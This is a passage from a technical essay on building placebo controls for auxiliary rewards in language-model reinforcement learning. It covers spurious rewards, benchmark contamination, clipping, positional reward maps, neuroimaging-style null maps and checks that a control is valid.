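Clipping also kept training stable. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in its first 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 when its gradients exploded.

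The two sides still disagree. Shao and colleagues originally left the exact mechanism to future work. In their February 2026 revision, two months after the challenge, they present clipping as the explanation.

### Memorized test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems during pre-training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures dropped to 0.0% and 2.0%.

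This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that the model's training data contained test problems, but it doesn't show that contamination caused the gains from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions, with nested fractions and powers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

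However, these expressions are not only newer than the MATH-500 problems but also long calculations with decimal answers. The untrained model's accuracy on them falls steadily as the number of steps grows. Random rewards may have failed because the model had no good method for these problems that training could strengthen.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the effect inside Qwen2.5 and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts any problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes contamination instead of testing for it independently.

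Contamination can't explain every case. Mao and colleagues' OLMo-2 runs improved on synthetic problems, which the model couldn't have memorized. *Exploration vs Exploitation* overstates the evidence from R1-Distill-Llama-8B's gain. The gain shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but the paper notes that the model's base and teacher models both show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's failure to make similar gains in the same study is more informative. That model is probably contaminated too, so contamination doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

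### Prompts and answer format

A low starting score can also make training look more effective than it was. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text that marks out a user's question, sharply lowered the accuracy of the base models, which had never trained on dialogue in that form. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it had without the template.

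Changing the prompt alone can raise scores almost as much as training on random rewards. In the online post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from adding a few worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning, without training.

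Format doesn't explain the differences between models. In Wu and colleagues' replication, random rewards raised the score of the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, made little difference to the instruction-tuned version, and eventually lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score.

### Methods the model already knows

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code. Shao and colleagues found that 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. (One of their tables gives 35.0% for answers without code, but 28.0% is the figure that fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%.

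Their breakdown of the test problems shows that most of the gain came on those where the model switched from words to code. After 150 steps of random rewards, it had switched on 142 of the 500 problems, and its accuracy on them had risen from 23.9% to 69.0%, which accounts for 64 of the 78 correct answers it gained overall. On the 268 problems where it used code before and after training, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.8%. The model seems to have used code, its more accurate method, more often without getting better at it.

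Direct interventions support this explanation. When Shao and colleagues made each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose by 15.0 points without training. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when responses had to avoid Python to earn it. But the reward for wrong answers still worked on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so using code can't explain all of the gains. The researchers also mention that responses became less repetitive.

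The same habit of writing code can be harmful in another model. OLMo2-7B-SFT used code in 98.0% of its solutions but was right 21.0% of the time with code, compared with 40.0% without. Its score fell under the format reward and the reward for wrong answers, but rose by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when these rewards also required a response without Python.

Mao and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt matter. They took an OLMo-2 checkpoint that scored 20.5% on arithmetic and replaced the questions in its training prompts with random tokens. In one condition they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. In the other, the whole prompt was random tokens. Each condition used random rewards and 32 seeds. The best run with the instruction reached 68.5%, while no run without it ever scored above 23%.

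Neither condition gave the model a problem to solve, so the rewards couldn't have reinforced correct answers to the training questions, even by luck. The instruction must have prompted useful behaviour that some of the random updates then strengthened. That behaviour might be as simple as writing the final answer in the right place. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may only have learned a more reliable way to produce answers. The 68.5% is also the best of 32 runs, so it is weak evidence of how a typical run performs.

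*Exploration vs Exploitation* offers a different account, in which stronger models benefit because a coin toss rewards fewer of their responses by mistake. In a group of G responses, n of them correct, an accurate checker would give the correct ones a total centred reward of n(G − n)/G. The paper calculates that random rewards remove all of this on average. This is true for weak and strong models alike. The account may explain why accuracy fluctuates less in stronger models, but not why it rises. It also can't explain why two OLMo-2 checkpoints gained such different amounts from identical stored responses and rewards.

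### What is agreed and what is open

Researchers agree that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, that the gains depend heavily on the starting model, and that results from Qwen2.5-Math alone are a poor basis for general claims. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including spurious-reward baselines as diagnostic controls. There is also good evidence that Qwen2.5's training data included MATH-500 and that the model's score depends strongly on the prompt.

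The main open question is which property of a model makes it gain from rewards that carry no information. For Qwen2.5-Math, the best-supported answer is that the model already has a method that works well but uses it too rarely. Recalling memorized solutions could be one such method. No study has measured how much of the 21.4-point gain would remain with a good prompt and uncontaminated problems. The role of clipping is also unsettled, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* cites Oertell and colleagues (2025), who dispute whether random rewards consistently improve reasoning.

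None of these experiments used a learned preference reward. The same mechanisms could still affect training with one, because PPO and GRPO clip the same way wherever the reward comes from. A chat model may also have a habit that judges like, such as giving structured answers, and random rewards could strengthen it. But the 21.4-point gain from random rewards is relative to no training. In an experiment with a base reward, the no-auxiliary arm may already have learned to use the better method, which would leave less for the placebo to add.

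### A series of placebos for one auxiliary loss

Wang's experiments with household agents, published in July 2026, show that a placebo can improve a model even when the base reward already works. They also include the most complete series of placebos found for any auxiliary training signal. All the arms below used Qwen3-4B and a reward for completing the task. The first three placebos, like the learned signal, added a loss that made the agent more likely to write a given target text at each step.

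- True targets: a correct description of what the agent would observe next
- Shuffled targets: real descriptions attached to the wrong situations
- Random vocabulary: unrelated words in the format of a description
- Bare words: random words without the format
- Doubled compute: two passes over each batch, with no target text
- Sign noise: a gradient term of matching structure with random signs, so that it had no consistent direction

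Wang measured success with a final test of 140 games and a late-training average over the last six checks of 32 games each. The table gives percentages for seeds 0, 42 and 96 in that order, with a dash where there is no result.

| Arm | Final test | Late-training average |
|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary loss | 42.9 / 40.7 / 48.6 | 49.5 / 39.1 / 51.6 |
| True targets | 68.6 / 57.9 / 52.1 | 69.3 / 63.5 / 50.0 |
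| Shuffled targets | 81.4 / 67.9 / – | 76.0 / 60.4 / 48.9 |
| Random vocabulary | 87.1 / – / – | 73.4 / 77.6 / 60.9 |
| Bare words | 67.9 / – / – | 61.5 / – / – |
| Doubled compute | 48.6 / – / – | 48.9 / – / – |
| Sign noise | – / – / – | 43.2 / – / – |

Doubling the compute made little difference, so extra passes over the data don't explain the gain. Sign noise also made little difference, which suggests that the extra loss had to push consistently toward some text. It didn't matter whether that text was correct. Wang concludes that the auxiliary update produced the gain by acting as a regularizer, a constraint that improves training regardless of its content.

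The negative half of that conclusion is well supported. If learning to predict the world had caused the gain, shuffled targets and random vocabulary should have done clearly worse than true targets, and they didn't. They weren't reliably better either. Over three seeds, the late-training average was 66.2% for these two placebos together and 60.9% for true targets, a small difference given that the true-target arm ranged from 50.0% to 69.3%. For seed 96, neither true nor shuffled targets had a higher late-training average than the arm without an auxiliary loss.

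"Regularizer" names the effect more than it explains it. The arms rule out several causes but don't show what the update improves. Practice in writing the required format might account for part of the gain, since bare words scored lower than true targets late in training (61.5% against 69.3%), but the two scored almost the same on the final test.

Another arm of Wang's experiment suggests that ordinary GRPO training was working badly on these tasks. An agent with no auxiliary signal reached 57.9% on the final test when GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, compared with an average of 59.5% for the three agents with true targets. Removing that division and adding an uninformative reward are unrelated changes, but they may have fixed the same weakness. Wang didn't test them together.

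The gain also shrank in new settings. On games set in unfamiliar rooms, the average advantage of true targets over no auxiliary loss fell from 15.4 points to 7.9. On a simulated shopping task, true targets raised the score by 3.0 points with one seed and lowered it by 14.0 with another.

Several arms have a single seed, and Wang tested only one family of models, though Wang did register predictions before the runs finished. The larger limitation for preference training is that an auxiliary loss pushes the policy toward texts chosen in advance and bypasses group normalization, whereas a reward can only strengthen or weaken responses that the policy writes itself. The closest equivalent in a reward experiment is a placebo with a consistent direction. Wang's results are a good reason to include one, because the true targets would have looked useful if the sign-noise arm had been the only control.

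### When the placebo improves the model

A placebo that improves the model is still a valid control. Replacing it with a weaker one would make the placebo's gain look like an effect of the learned reward's content. Suppose the no-auxiliary arm scores 50%, the placebo 65% and the learned reward 68%. The learned reward's content has added 3 points under this form of delivery, and the other 15 need a separate explanation.

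The easiest check is to score the finished models again with a better prompt and a more tolerant answer checker. If the three arms then score 64%, 65% and 68%, most of the placebo's gain came from format, and the content effect is unchanged. The untrained model should be scored the same way, because a good prompt may give it most of the gain without training. A repeat evaluation, using problems or conversations newer than the model, tests for memorized answers. For preference rewards, it helps to use new prompts and a judge that was not used to train the reward model.

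The next step is to look for changes in the model's habits. Shao and colleagues found the switch to code by counting responses that contained the word "python", and an experimenter can count lists, refusals, hedges or repeated passages just as easily. If a habit became more common in the placebo arm, rewarding it directly in another arm will test whether it can produce the gain. Comparing only the prompts on which the habit changed is less reliable, because training determined which prompts those were.

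To test whether clipping causes the placebo's gain, the experimenter can take a single update from each batch in every arm and see whether the gain disappears. This changes the number of responses or the number of updates, so the no-auxiliary arm needs the same change. Several seeds are essential because the disagreement over clipping arose partly from runs that varied widely.

Testing a second model family shows whether the placebo's gain depends on the starting model. If the placebo helps only one family but the learned reward beats it in both, the two results together are stronger evidence that the learned reward's content matters than either result alone. If the learned reward also helps only the family that gains from the placebo, it may be reinforcing the same existing behavior that the placebo does.

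If training with the placebo raises the score so much that little room for improvement remains, the experimenter can train one model with the placebo until its score levels off, then start the no-auxiliary, placebo and learned-reward arms from copies of that model. Any further advantage of the learned reward is then less likely to come from habits that random updates could have strengthened. The result applies to the placebo-trained model and may not hold for the original one.

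If the learned reward and the placebo still perform equally well, an experimenter may want to keep the placebo and drop the preference labels. Wang's agents are a reason not to make a random reward or random text a permanent part of training. An ordinary change, such as removing a division from the normalization or writing a better prompt, may give the same gain with less risk.

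## Preserve position and spatial structure

Some auxiliary rewards vary within a response. A reward model can score each token (a word or part of a word), each step of a solution or each region of an image. A reward for using a computer can vary over screen coordinates, and a model that learns to predict brain activity can receive a score for each location in the brain. In all these cases the reward is a map of values over positions, so the placebo has to be a similar map.

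Most such maps are spatially autocorrelated, meaning that neighbouring positions have similar values. Most also have a positional bias, meaning that certain places, such as the last sentence of an answer or the centre of an image, tend to get higher values in every response. Neither property depends on the quality of the response. A free shuffle, which assigns the values to positions completely at random, destroys both properties along with the content. A learned reward may then beat the placebo only because its values were smooth or were high near the end.

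### A ten-token example

The first row of the table shows the weights a reward model gave to ten tokens. Training multiplies each token's update by its weight. The weights in every row add up to 40.

| Map | Weights for tokens 1 to 10 | Average jump between neighbours | Total for tokens 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1 1 2 2 3 5 6 5 7 8 | 1.0 | 31 |
| Free shuffle | 5 2 1 6 7 3 1 8 5 2 | 3.2 | 19 |
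| Circular shift by four | 6 5 7 8 1 1 2 2 3 5 | 1.7 | 13 |
| Block shuffle in pairs | 3 5 7 8 1 1 6 5 2 2 | 2.3 | 16 |
| Borrowed from another response | 2 1 1 3 4 4 3 5 8 9 | 1.2 | 29 |
| Borrowed order, learned values | 2 1 1 2 5 5 3 6 7 8 | 1.3 | 29 |

The free shuffle keeps only the map's ten values. If tokens 1 to 5 form one sentence and tokens 6 to 10 another, the learned map gives the second sentence more than three times the weight of the first (31 against 9), while the shuffle gives them almost equal weight (19 against 21). A learned map could therefore beat the shuffle just because it concentrates each update on one sentence, even if its choice of sentence is no better than chance.

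A circular shift moves every value the same number of places, and values that fall off the end return at the start. It keeps the exact values and their smoothness, except for one large jump where the old end meets the old beginning. It loses the positional bias because the high values at the end have moved to the start. The experimenter should draw the shift at random from 0 to 9, so that every token's average weight is 4.

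A block shuffle cuts the map into blocks and puts them in random order. It preserves smoothness only within each block, so longer blocks preserve more of it. Sentences are natural blocks in text. If the last step of a solution always contains the answer, the experimenter can leave that step in place and shuffle the others.

A map borrowed from another response keeps the smoothness and the positional bias, since both maps rise toward the end, but it has different values. The placebo in the last row of the table corrects this by placing the learned values in the rank order of the borrowed ones, just as the length placebo places them in order of length. The result has a correlation of 0.86 with the learned map. If the two responses have only the rise toward the end in common, it must account for the correlation, and a learned reward that beats this placebo is probably using the words of the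 response. The borrowed map should come from a different prompt, because two answers to the same question often share wording. If the responses differ in length, the experimenter can stretch the borrowed map to fit.

Position also affects strength when the map contains rewards instead of weights. In PPO, each token gets credit for the reward at its own position and all later ones, so a reward at token 10 credits ten tokens, while a reward at token 1 credits only one. Ignoring discounting and the companion network's predictions, the total credit is 287 for the learned map, 282 for the borrowed order and 187 for the circular shift. The shifted placebo would be about a third weaker than the learned reward despite having the same values.

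Rearranging values within a response also leaves its total unchanged. If the learned reward gives better responses higher totals, the placebo does too. Removing this difference in totals requires permuting rewards among whole responses as well.

### Token weights from a reward model

GRPO normally gives every token in a response the same advantage. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, used a reward model to distribute it unevenly. Their method, DATC, starts with a credit for each token t:

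d_t = g_t · k_t

Here k_t is the change in the policy's outputs that would make the token more likely, and g_t is the change that would raise the reward model's score, according to a local approximation. The credit is positive if the two changes point the same way. A response with T tokens and advantage A then gets the weights

w_t = T · softmax(A · d_t / τ)

The softmax function turns the credits into positive shares that add up to 1. The most helpful tokens in a good response get extra reinforcement, and the most harmful tokens in a bad one get extra suppression. The number τ keeps each weight between 0.25 and 4, and the average weight is always 1. Line breaks and end markers get a fixed weight of 1.

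The control randomly permutes the weights within each response, leaving the fixed ones in place. All arms use the same reward for the whole response, so ordinary GRPO is the no-auxiliary arm. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B-Base after light fine-tuning. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are win rates against reference answers, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and MT-Bench is a score out of 10.

| Arm | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Reward-model score | MT-Bench |
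|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.00 | 3.15 | 3.75 | 6.53 |
| GRPO | 37.39 | 28.49 | 10.87 | 7.70 |
| DATC | 49.57 | 39.31 | 13.35 | 7.99 |
| DATC, shuffled weights | 32.62 | 26.99 | 10.73 | 7.51 |
| DATC, no direction | 1.53 | 1.23 | −4.02 | 2.71 |

Shuffling the weights lowered DATC's score by 16.95 points on AlpacaEval and 12.32 on Arena-Hard. Lucky seeds are unlikely to explain these drops, since DATC's own scores had standard deviations of only 1.12 and 1.79 across three seeds. DATC also beat GRPO, so its advantage isn't just due to a harmful placebo. Uneven weights alone were clearly not enough, and their placement mattered.

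The shuffled arm was slightly worse than GRPO on all four measures. Each token's weight averages 1 over shuffles, so apart from the effects of clipping, shuffling adds noise to GRPO's update without changing its average. The noise may explain the lower scores, but the study doesn't report how much the shuffled arm's results vary between seeds.

The loss from shuffling doesn't show that the reward model's judgement of particular words caused the gain. Shuffling also removes any tendency to favour the beginning or end of a response, or to favour names and numbers over words like "the". It also breaks the link between the weights and the policy's certainty. When the policy is almost sure of a token, k_t and d_t are both close to zero, so the highest and lowest weights go to tokens where the policy was unsure. Shuffling moves many of these weights to tokens that have almost no effect on the update.

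A better placebo would shift the reward model's gradients along the response and then recompute the weights using the policy's real probabilities. The extreme weights would still fall on uncertain tokens, but the reward model's information would be matched to the wrong tokens. An additional arm that uses weights from another response whose advantage has the same sign would test for positional bias.

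The arm without direction leaves the weights in place. It replaces d_t with the product of the sizes of g_t and k_t, which measures how strongly a token could affect the reward but not whether the effect is good. This arm can't serve as a neutral control, because it made the model far worse than it was before reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that tokens with large effects were reinforced more in good responses and suppressed less in bad ones, so they became more likely either way.

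Using the reward model to place credit doesn't always work better than placing it randomly. RED, an earlier method that places credit according to how the reward model's score changes as a response grows, reached 13.21% on AlpacaEval in the same experiment, far below the score with shuffled weights.

Hu and colleagues ran the shuffle only in the setting where DATC had its largest advantage over GRPO on AlpacaEval, 12.18 points. On the instruction-tuned version of the model, the advantage was 0.86 points, less than the standard deviation between seeds, so there was little advantage to test with a control. People also preferred DATC's responses to those of GRPO and two other methods on 65% of 120 prompts, but that comparison didn't include the shuffled arm.

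### Random rewards on a screen

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to find things on a screen. The model gets a screenshot and an instruction and returns a box. The answer is correct if the centre of the box lies inside the true one. The main part of the reward is a Gaussian, a smooth hill centred on the target:

R = exp(−½ [(Δx/σ_x)² + (Δy/σ_y)²])

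Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the predicted and true centres, and σ_x and σ_y are half the target's width and height. For a button 100 pixels wide, a prediction 50 pixels to one side of the centre scores 0.61, and one 100 pixels away scores 0.14. A second term compares the position and size of the two boxes. A formula computes the reward from labelled screenshots, so the reward is neither learned nor built on another reward.

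Two control runs replaced this reward with random numbers. With numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2, a test of finding screen elements, fell from 90.6% to 87.9% over 3,000 steps. With coin tosses, it fell from 88.6% to 84.5%. The model scored 88.8% before training and reached 93.3% with the full Gaussian reward. Unlike in some of the mathematics experiments, random rewards brought no lasting gain.

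Tang and colleagues believe coin tosses gave the worse result because the zeros block learning half the time. But under GRPO, a zero in a mixed group gives a response a negative advantage, which changes the policy. With eight responses to each instruction, all the tosses agree in only one group in 128. The two runs also differed by 2 points at their first measurement, so the gap between them may have little to do with the type of noise.

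We can learn little from the random runs about the benefit of a smooth reward, because two predictions one pixel apart could get completely different values. A stricter control would keep the Gaussian but centre it on the wrong place. Nearby predictions would then earn similar rewards, which would still rise toward a single point. If the model improved anyway, the smooth shape would account for part of the gain. For example, it could have taught the model to return boxes of a sensible size or to aim for the middle of an element instead of its edge.

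Other results in the study make this control worth running. A reward of 1 inside the true box and 0 outside produced an accuracy of 87.4%, and a Gaussian cut off at the edge of the box produced 88.4%. Neither improved on the untrained model, so the correct location wasn't enough without a reward that extended beyond the box. The study didn't test whether the smooth reward would improve accuracy without the correct location.

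The choice of wrong position determines what the control tests. A random point may fall on an empty part of the screen, which the model could learn to recognise as an unlikely target. Choosing another element on the same screen avoids this problem and tests whether the model has to learn which element the instruction describes. A target position from a different screenshot preserves the general layout, such as menus near the top, but may also fall on empty space.

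Distance also affects the reward: with the 100-pixel button, a point 200 pixels from the peak gets a reward of only 0.0003. If every prediction in a group is that far away, the rewards are almost identical, and GRPO's normalization can magnify the tiny differences to full strength. A misplaced reward can also teach the model to click on the wrong things. The experimenter should therefore choose a new wrong place at random each time and include a no-auxiliary arm to measure any harm.

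### Brain recordings as training targets

*The Score Is Not the Structure* used a different kind of shuffle, which kept each brain pattern intact but assigned it to the wrong sentence. The study trained small language models from the Pythia family on 627 sentences that people had read in a brain scanner. An auxiliary loss pushed each model to arrange the sentences as the brain recordings did. The study measured the match with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two systems place the same items relative to one another and equals 1 if the arrangements are identical.

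The auxiliary loss raised the smallest model's alignment score from 0.095 to 0.337. The score still reached 0.31 when shuffled targets or random noise of the same dimensions replaced the real targets, and shuffled targets produced about 88% of the rise. Across three model sizes, these controls recovered 83% to 92% of the score for the real targets. The part of the score that depended on the real pairing was small, between 0.028 and 0.068, but reliably above zero.

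Some similarity exists before any training, since the shuffled targets scored 0.204 against the real ones with no language model involved. The study had compressed the recordings of 627 sentences to 128 dimensions, and 128/627 is 0.204. With 32, 64 or 256 dimensions, the scores were equally close to the corresponding ratios. This baseline applies only to comparisons between two sets of targets. Subtracting it from a model's score would be wrong, because a model can score below it, as the one trained without the auxiliary loss did at 0.095. Because of this baseline, experimenters should compare a placebo map with the learned map before they train on either.

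The real targets have to beat both controls because each control rules out a different explanation. Shuffled targets are still real brain recordings, so they have the usual patterns of brain activity. If the real targets beat only the noise, the improvement might come from those general patterns rather than from the match with the sentences. If the real targets beat only the shuffled ones, the wrong pairings might have harmed the model. If they beat both, the match between recordings and sentences is the better explanation.

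The real targets beat both controls on the alignment score but not on grammar. On BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences, the smallest model scored 74.5% with real targets, 74.2% with shuffled targets, 73.6% with noise and 74.1% with no auxiliary loss. None of the differences from the real targets was statistically significant, and all four scores were below the 76.9% the model had scored before this training.

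*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* permuted a sequence of brain images. In one of its datasets, participants read a chapter of *Harry Potter* while a scanner took an image every two seconds. Blood flow changes over several seconds, so successive images resemble each other. Permuting the images destroys this smoothness as well as their match with the text, whereas a circular shift of the whole recording would break the match but preserve the smoothness.

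The study's positive result has another problem. Models trained to predict the real recordings beat the control in every setting, but the control was trained against predicting permuted images, so the two arms differed in the direction of training as well as in the pairing. A matched placebo would have been trained to predict the permuted images. In some settings, the original model without extra training was stronger than the one trained on brain data.

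### Null maps from neuroimaging

Neuroimaging researchers often need to know whether two brain maps match, such as a map of a receptor and a map of a disease's effects. *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps* explains that nearby areas tend to be more alike than distant ones. Two smooth maps can therefore match over large areas by chance, and comparing them with maps whose values have been shuffled freely exaggerates how surprising the match is. Researchers instead use null maps that keep a real map's smoothness but not the locations of its values.

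The spin test compares two brain maps by rotating one of them to create null maps. It treats the surface of each half of the brain as a sphere and gives each region a point on it. In the version described in *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization*, researchers rotate all the points together by a random angle, and each original region takes the value of the closest rotated region. They then measure how well the rotated map matches the other map, and repeat this 1,000 times. The original match is convincing if very few rotations produce a match as strong.

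The medial wall is a part of the sphere with no cortex to measure, and rotation moves it over cortical regions. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* leaves out the affected values, while the blood perfusion study uses the next closest region, which can repeat some values and lose others. *Integrating brainstem and cortical functional architectures* uses the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs every original region with a different rotated one, so no value is used twice.

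Rotation also works only on surfaces that can be mapped onto a sphere. For deeper brain structures and the cerebellum, *Cognition emerges from phase dynamics of intrinsic coordination* used Moran spectral randomization, which generates random maps with the right smoothness based on the distances between locations.

BrainSMASH, another common tool, needs only the distances too. It describes smoothness with a variogram, which shows how much values differ at each distance. In the ten-token example, the average squared difference in the learned map is 1.4 between neighbours and 20 between tokens five places apart. In the free shuffle the figures are 13.7 and 16, so distance hardly matters. BrainSMASH shuffles a map, smooths it and rescales it until its variogram resembles the original's. According to *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects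 modeling*, the new value at location v is

X'_v = Σ_j w_{v,P(j)} X_j + w_0 z_v

X_j is an original value and P(j) is its location after the shuffle. The weights w smooth and rescale the values, and z_v is random noise. The formula changes the set of values, but researchers can restore the original set by replacing each new value with the original value of the same rank.

A single variogram describes the average smoothness of the whole map. If one half of a map is smooth and the other is rough, the surrogate will tend to have medium smoothness everywhere. The methods can also perform differently on very smooth maps. *Transcriptional cartography integrates multiscale biology of the human cortex* considers the spin test the most effective protection against false matches for such maps. But in *Neuronal timescales are functionally dynamic and shaped by cortical microarchitecture*, the spin test,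 a variogram method and Moran randomization all gave similar results.

### Use null maps as rewards

None of these neuroimaging studies used a null map as a reward in training. The closest is *Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD*, which simulated the drug's effects with a map of one receptor gene, then replaced that map with BrainSMASH surrogates and reran the simulation. This tested whether the results depended on where the gene is expressed or would arise from any equally smooth map, which is also what a placebo reward has to test.

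In neuroimaging, researchers use thousands of null maps to estimate how strong a match can arise by chance. Thousands of training runs would take too much compute, so an experimenter would instead draw a new null map for each response within one run. The placebo arm then measures the average effect of training on such maps.

For text, a circular shift is equivalent to a spin test, with the response's end joined to its start to form a ring. For flat maps, *Human connectome topology directs cortical traveling waves and shapes frequency gradients* shifted each map in both directions, rotated it, and filled the gaps by reflecting the values at the border. The same procedure would work for a reward over an image, but it suits screens less well because a rotated reward may peak in the space between two buttons.

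Rotations and shifts assume that any value could occur at any position, so they remove positional bias. To keep this bias, an experimenter can average the learned maps of many responses at each position, subtract that average from the map being tested, shift only the differences, and add them back to the average. If the average map for ten-token responses is 1 1 2 2 4 4 5 5 8 8, the learned map in the example differs from it by 0 0 0 0 −1 1 1 0 −1 0. Shifting these differences by four places and adding them back gives 2 1 1 2 4 4 5 5 7 9. This placebo still rises toward the end, but its smaller variations no longer match the words.

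Another arm could give every response the average map alone. If this arm did as well as the one using the learned map, the reward model would not need a response's content to place the credit. Position can still be part of real quality, since a solution's last line may deserve more weight for containing the answer. A learned map that performs only as well as the average map may therefore capture something useful, but the experimenter could get the same benefit from a fixed list of weights.

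## Check that the control is valid

Even when a placebo matches the learned reward's strength and structure, the comparison can fail, for instance because a bug stops the learned reward from reaching the policy. Most of the checks below need only training logs, a held-out set of preference pairs or a short pilot run, but testing whether the experiment could detect a real effect may take extra experimental arms.

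### The placebo lacks the information under test

A placebo has to lack whatever is claimed to cause the improvement, but it can keep everything else. The same placebo can therefore be valid for one claim and invalid for another.

| Claim about the learned reward | Valid placebo | Invalid placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Its scores contain useful information of some kind | Permuted reward | Length placebo, because length may be the useful information |
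| It contains useful information besides length | Length placebo | Permuted reward, because a reward for length alone could beat it |
| The human judgements add something to the policy's own confidence | A reward computed from that confidence | Permuted reward, because confidence alone could beat it |
| A recent edit to the reward model helped | The same model retrained on its own unedited judgements | A model trained on shuffled labels, because the unedited judgements could beat it |

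Wang's shuffled targets, for example, are a valid placebo for the claim that accurate predictions improved the agents. They can't be used to test whether practice in describing household scenes helps, because the shuffled targets were still real descriptions of such scenes. Testing that requires the random-vocabulary targets.

To check a placebo that is meant to contain no information, the experimenter can use it to score a few thousand held-out preference pairs. It should score the preferred response higher about half the time. Among responses to the same prompt, its scores should also have almost no correlation with the learned reward, the evaluator's scores or response length.

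Chance accuracy on held-out pairs does not show that a placebo reward model is valid. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the preferred and rejected labels in a random share of the pairs. Swapping half the pairs makes the labels random, so the model trained on them is a shuffled-label placebo. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was at chance, but its scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length. If the evaluator favours long answers, a policy trained on this placebo would have an unfair advantage.

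A placebo can also lack the information and still teach the policy something. In the first yoked experiment of *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, the yoked copies' rewards did not depend on their answers, but pressing B first still incurred a small penalty, and they learned to avoid it. They pressed A twice in 2,369 of 4,096 plays, while the copies with control did so in 23. Comparing the placebo policy's behavior with that of the no-auxiliary policy would reveal such side effects.

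### Both rewards act in the same way

The learned reward and the placebo should go through the same loss. The written description of the method isn't enough to confirm this, because the code may do something else. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) checked its authors' earlier experiments, in which a small language model learned Connect Four from a teacher program's moves. According to the original description, a move's weight in the loss was negative if its game went worse than average, to discourage that move. But in all 1,400 updates with usable logs, the loss was a positive multiple, between 0.25 and 1.25, of the loss for simply copying the teacher, even for a batch whose weight should have been −1.70. The model seems to have learned to copy the teacher's moves, some more strongly than others, instead of learning to avoid the bad ones.

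To catch this kind of error, an experimenter can recompute the loss for one batch in each arm from the logged rewards and probabilities.

The two rewards should also start and stop at the same training step, fall on the same tokens and apply to the same prompts. In their DPO experiments, Gwak and Ritter kept a prompt only if every scoring method produced a pair of responses with a large enough score gap. Otherwise, each method's model would have trained on whichever prompts gave that method a large enough gap.

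The two rewards must match in spread within groups and, if they vary by position, in smoothness. A common mistake is to log only the average reward, which doesn't affect the update under GRPO. Wang's code added the prediction reward and the penalty for invalid actions separately, so it could have recorded how much each contributed to the spread. But it recorded only batch averages, so Wang had to infer from other arms which of the two had caused the collapse.

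### The reward reached the policy

A reward can exist in the code and hardly ever affect training. In several experiments, Luan and colleagues had a language model score Connect Four moves in advance and stored the scores in a table. During training, the program looked up each move and added nothing if the table had no entry. In the first experiment, only 2.47% of lookups in the arm with this reward found a score. In a later one with a larger table, 19.69% did, but most of those scores were zero, so the reward changed the total for only 0.93% of moves. A learned reward that is applied this rarely would look no better than a placebo, even if its scores were good.

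An auxiliary reward can be consistently non-zero and still have no effect on training. If every response earns a style reward of 0.9, the logged average is 0.9, but the constant cancels out of GRPO's advantage, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves. The experimenter should compute each response's advantage with and without the auxiliary term and record the average absolute change. This average should be clearly above zero and similar in the learned-reward and placebo arms.

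### The arms get equal tuning, compute and choice of checkpoint

Luan and colleagues ran the arm with the larger table for 100 updates, and it won 48.9% of its games. The available runs without an auxiliary reward were much shorter, so nobody can tell whether the stored scores helped. Unequal tuning is harder to notice than this difference in compute, which is easy to spot in the logs.

Suppose an experimenter trains two placebo arms, A and B, at four learning rates. A scores 50, 54, 52 and 48, and B scores 49, 50, 54 and 51, so both average 51. If the experimenter finds the best learning rate for A and uses it for both, A beats B 54 to 50. If each arm uses its own best learning rate, they tie at 54.

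This example is a placebo-against-placebo comparison. Neither arm has content, so a consistent advantage for one of them must come from the procedure. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, used such comparisons to examine claims that models of fly brain circuits work better with the fly's real wiring than with shuffled wiring. These models need settings that nobody has measured, such as how excitable each type of cell is, and researchers often adjust them until the model with the real wiring works.

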